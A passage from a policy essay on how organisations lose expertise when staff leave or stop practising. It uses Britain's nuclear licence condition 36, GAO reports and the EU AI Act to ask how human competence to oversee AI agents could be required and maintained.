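These measures don't help for long unless someone is learning the job. In 2024 GAO recommended that the Energy Department's nuclear clean-up office develop a "multigenerational pipeline" of staff. The department agreed, but that recommendation and nine others were still open in March 2026. The office planned to hire about 174 people in fiscal 2026, fewer than half as many as it had lost the year before. GAO reports that 35% of the remaining staff will be eligible to retire by 2030.

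Hiring beginners addresses the third route of loss, in which newcomers never learn, only if their work teaches them. Someone who spends two years approving an agent's output may learn little more than how to approve it. Each company also has a reason to leave the hiring to others, because it may pay to train an employee and then lose them to a competitor.

Institutions usually respond to departures with documentation and exit interviews. These work best for relational knowledge, the kind that people could write down. But an interviewer who doesn't know the job can't ask about what the expert takes for granted. Institutions would probably capture more by having the expert watch a successor handle real cases and writing down every correction.

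Offices often don't take even simple steps to retain knowledge. In *Mitigating the Loss of Institutional Knowledge*, Murray (2025) surveyed purchasing staff at the US Office of Naval Research. They wanted better handovers and succession planning, and the office had no regular process for checking how it captured important knowledge.

A new policy may not slow the loss. Lee (2024), in *Tolerated Organizational Forgetting in the U.S. Air Force*, interviewed 26 civilian employees from eight Air Force organisations that kept losing knowledge despite policies against it. Other tasks took priority, nobody was accountable for the loss, managers focused on near-term goals, and many procedures existed only in people's heads. The interviews can't show how much knowledge the Air Force lost, but they help explain why sensible advice about handovers has so little effect when nobody has to follow it.

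### Britain's licence condition 36

Each British nuclear site needs a licence, and an operator that breaks a licence condition commits a criminal offence. Nuclear Engineering International reports that condition 36, which covers changes to an operator's organisation, became part of every site licence in August 1999.

By then, inspectors had seen the effects of uncontrolled changes at Dounreay, a nuclear site in northern Scotland. A 1998 audit concluded that losing experienced workers, using more contractors and blurring responsibility for safety had weakened the site, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In spring 1999 inspectors audited British Energy, a privatised company whose two subsidiaries ran eight nuclear power stations and had been cutting staff for years.

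The subsidiaries already had procedures for managing the cuts, which earlier inspections had found generally acceptable. The audit looked at the results and included interviews with more than 250 people, according to a copy that the American campaign group Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000) sent to US regulators. One subsidiary had never formally worked out the minimum skills it needed, and several important specialisms now depended on a single expert. The other kept a register of qualified people but had no procedure for removing someone who had stopped practising a skill.

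Managers had also weakened the safeguards. They could reduce a requirement to have a trained replacement before someone left to a promise to "provide training". Some managers signed the justification for a departure after the person had gone. Where the workload had not fallen as planned, contractors, including some of the staff who had just left, filled the gaps. Supervising them added to the remaining employees' work.

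The inspectors found no immediate danger at the power stations, but they required the company to stop cutting until it could show that its forecasts were reliable and that further changes would not affect safety. Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure* reports that they made 103 recommendations.

#### What the condition requires

*LC 36*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the full text of the condition, which ONR now enforces. An operator must "provide and maintain" enough money and people to run the site safely. It must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, classify each change by its importance, and document why the change is safe. ONR can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs ONR's consent to restart it.

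ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) suggests four categories, which operators may adapt.

| Category | Possible effect if the change goes wrong | Example | What ONR expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major reduction in safety, on and off the site | Large-scale downsizing or outsourcing of an important safety function | The operator waits for ONR's formal agreement |
| 2 | Significant reduction across much of a site | A much smaller safety team | The operator gives at least 20 working days' notice, and waits if ONR wants to review the change |
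| 3 | Minor reduction in one plant or department | A slightly smaller team | The operator records the change, and ONR can review it |
| 4 | Little or none | Staff leaving when a project ends | Same as category 3 |

Operators must choose the category without counting the precautions they plan to take. Otherwise a manager could classify a dangerous cut as minor by promising good training. Operators also must not split one large change into several small ones, a practice ONR calls "salami slicing".

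For the more serious changes, the operator assesses the risks of both the final arrangement and the transition. ONR advises consulting the people who do the work, because they may be the only ones who know what it requires. The plan can include trial periods in which new arrangements run alongside the old, and points where the change stops until managers confirm that it is safe to continue. Managers watch for early signs of trouble, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs. If the possible consequences are serious, the operator may need to keep the ability to reverse the change for a while.

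ONR lists moving offices among the changes that can harm safety, because key staff may leave. USDA expected most of its economists to leave when it moved their agency to Kansas City. Under a rule like condition 36, USDA would have had to explain beforehand how the agency could do its work without them.

#### The baseline

An operator can't judge a proposed staff cut unless it knows how many people it needs. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) describes how operators work this out. They list every role that could affect nuclear safety, including managers, control-room staff and maintenance workers. For each role, they state how many people they need, what those people must be able to do, and why that is enough. They then compare these requirements with the staff they have.

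Operators also look for weak points, such as roles that only one person can fill, experts who will soon retire, and dependence on contractors. They need a plan for each, and should review the whole baseline at least once a year. They must not assume that their current staffing is right, and inspectors check that people can actually do the jobs assigned to them. The Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a guide from a nuclear industry group, treats the baseline as a large part of the "safety case for the organisation".

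The American clean-up office could reduce its number of vacancies just by lowering its estimate of the staff it needs. A British operator would have to justify the lower estimate, and could need ONR's agreement to make a large cut in oversight staff.

The evidence that condition 36 works is mostly indirect. ONR still uses it, and *Dounreay* (2024) describes one example, a May 2024 inspection of a reorganisation at that site. But Britain applied the condition to every site at once, so there are no similar sites without it to compare. The British Energy audit is better evidence of the problem than of whether the condition solves it. It also shows that a regulator has to check what happened to the staff, because the company's paperwork had looked acceptable two years earlier.

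### Could the condition cover AI agents?

Part of the guidance from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) could already apply to automation. ONR's list of common reasons for reorganising doesn't mention automation, but a nuclear operator that replaced safety staff with AI agents would be changing its resources. ONR also expects operators to consult the baseline, and review it if necessary, when the competence of people in listed roles changes. In principle, this covers an office where everyone stays but stops practising their skills.

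Staff might lose skills without anyone noticing, because skill decay doesn't leave a vacancy as a resignation does. A version for AI would therefore need planted errors or another regular test, with a minimum hit rate for each important role. Otherwise, people could stay listed after they stopped using a skill, as happened with the British Energy register.

Twenty working days' notice for every new model would also be unworkable, since agents change so often. Classifying changes by their effect on people's work would make more sense. Replacing one model with a slightly better one might only require recording the change and repeating the tests. Ending human review of benefit refusals would be a category 1 change, even if the software stayed the same.

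The most useful nuclear rules may be those on contractors. An operator must be an "intelligent customer", which means it must know enough to specify what it needs, supervise the work and decide whether to accept it. A welfare agency that bought an AI agent could have the same duty, and would fail it if only the vendor's staff could explain the agent's mistakes.

The system would be expensive to apply everywhere. Some nuclear companies have extended their baselines to environmental protection, security and ordinary workplace safety, and the Safety Directors Forum warns that this can take attention away from the most important roles. Requiring a staffing plan from every office that uses a chatbot would have the same effect. The duty would suit work where errors do serious harm and the people affected can't easily spot those errors. It would also need a regulator with the power to stop a change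 and enough experts of its own to know when to use it.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing a high-risk AI system between the company that provides it and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

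These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments made that year postponed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and welfare decisions, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

Article 26 of the Act clearly requires organisations to assign competent overseers. It arguably also requires them to keep those overseers competent, because someone who has forgotten the job no longer has the necessary competence. But this second requirement is weak, because the article sets no test or minimum amount of practice and doesn't make an employer consider oversight before cutting staff. A company could appoint a well-qualified reviewer and never find out that the reviewer's hit rate had later halved.

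An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets rules for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, monitor them, provide suitable human oversight, and train and assess the people who operate them. They had a year to comply or stop using the systems, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

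The requirement to assess operators is a little closer to a duty to maintain competence. But agencies decide for themselves what counts as adequate, and the memo doesn't require them to keep a minimum number of capable overseers or check how staff cuts would affect oversight. Agencies were also losing staff quickly in 2025, while they were supposed to be preparing to comply.

### Good advice that agencies can ignore

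To reorganise safely, American agencies can follow GAO's leading practices for agency reform, which include setting clear goals, involving employees and Congress, managing the change closely, and planning for the staff and skills they will need afterwards.

GAO found that USDA had followed some of these practices in its move to Kansas City but had barely involved employees, Congress or other interested parties. The two agencies that moved had followed many of the practices on workforce planning and training only in part or hardly at all. USDA generally agreed with GAO's recommendations but left them open for years.

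Much of this advice resembles condition 36, and following it would probably have given USDA more warning of what it was about to lose. But GAO can only make recommendations. It can't order an agency to stop, as ONR can with an operator, so an agency can accept every recommendation and still let its staff go before acting on them.

### Skills that may soon be obsolete

There is a good case for spending much less on slowing the loss. AI is improving so quickly that an office might pay for years of practice in a skill it never needs again. The pilots Casner studied no longer practised navigating by radio beacons, and airlines may be right to spend the training time on something else. Beginners could spend years preparing for jobs that disappear. Practising on real cases can also harm the public. If an AI agent makes fewer mistakes than a person, people whose cases go to a human for practice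 get worse decisions.

An office can avoid that last problem by using old cases, or by having the agent check the practice work. The cost is harder to avoid. Suppose the four salaries' worth of practice for a team of 40 costs £240,000 a year, and there is a 5% chance each year that the office will urgently need the skill. The practice pays for itself only if having the skill when it is needed would save more than £4.8 million. A small office that sorts routine enquiries should probably let the skill go. A national payroll has more reason to keep it, since Canada spent about C$771 million in a single year dealing with Phoenix's problems.

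An office can stop paying for practice at any time but may need years to rebuild a lost skill, so it is safer to wait for evidence before giving one up. The office can get that evidence by testing its staff and an AI checker on the same planted errors. If the checker catches nearly everything the staff catch, and still does when experts add new kinds of error, the office can safely spend less on keeping that skill. If the staff catch serious errors that the checker misses, the office has reason to keep them in practice at finding those errors.
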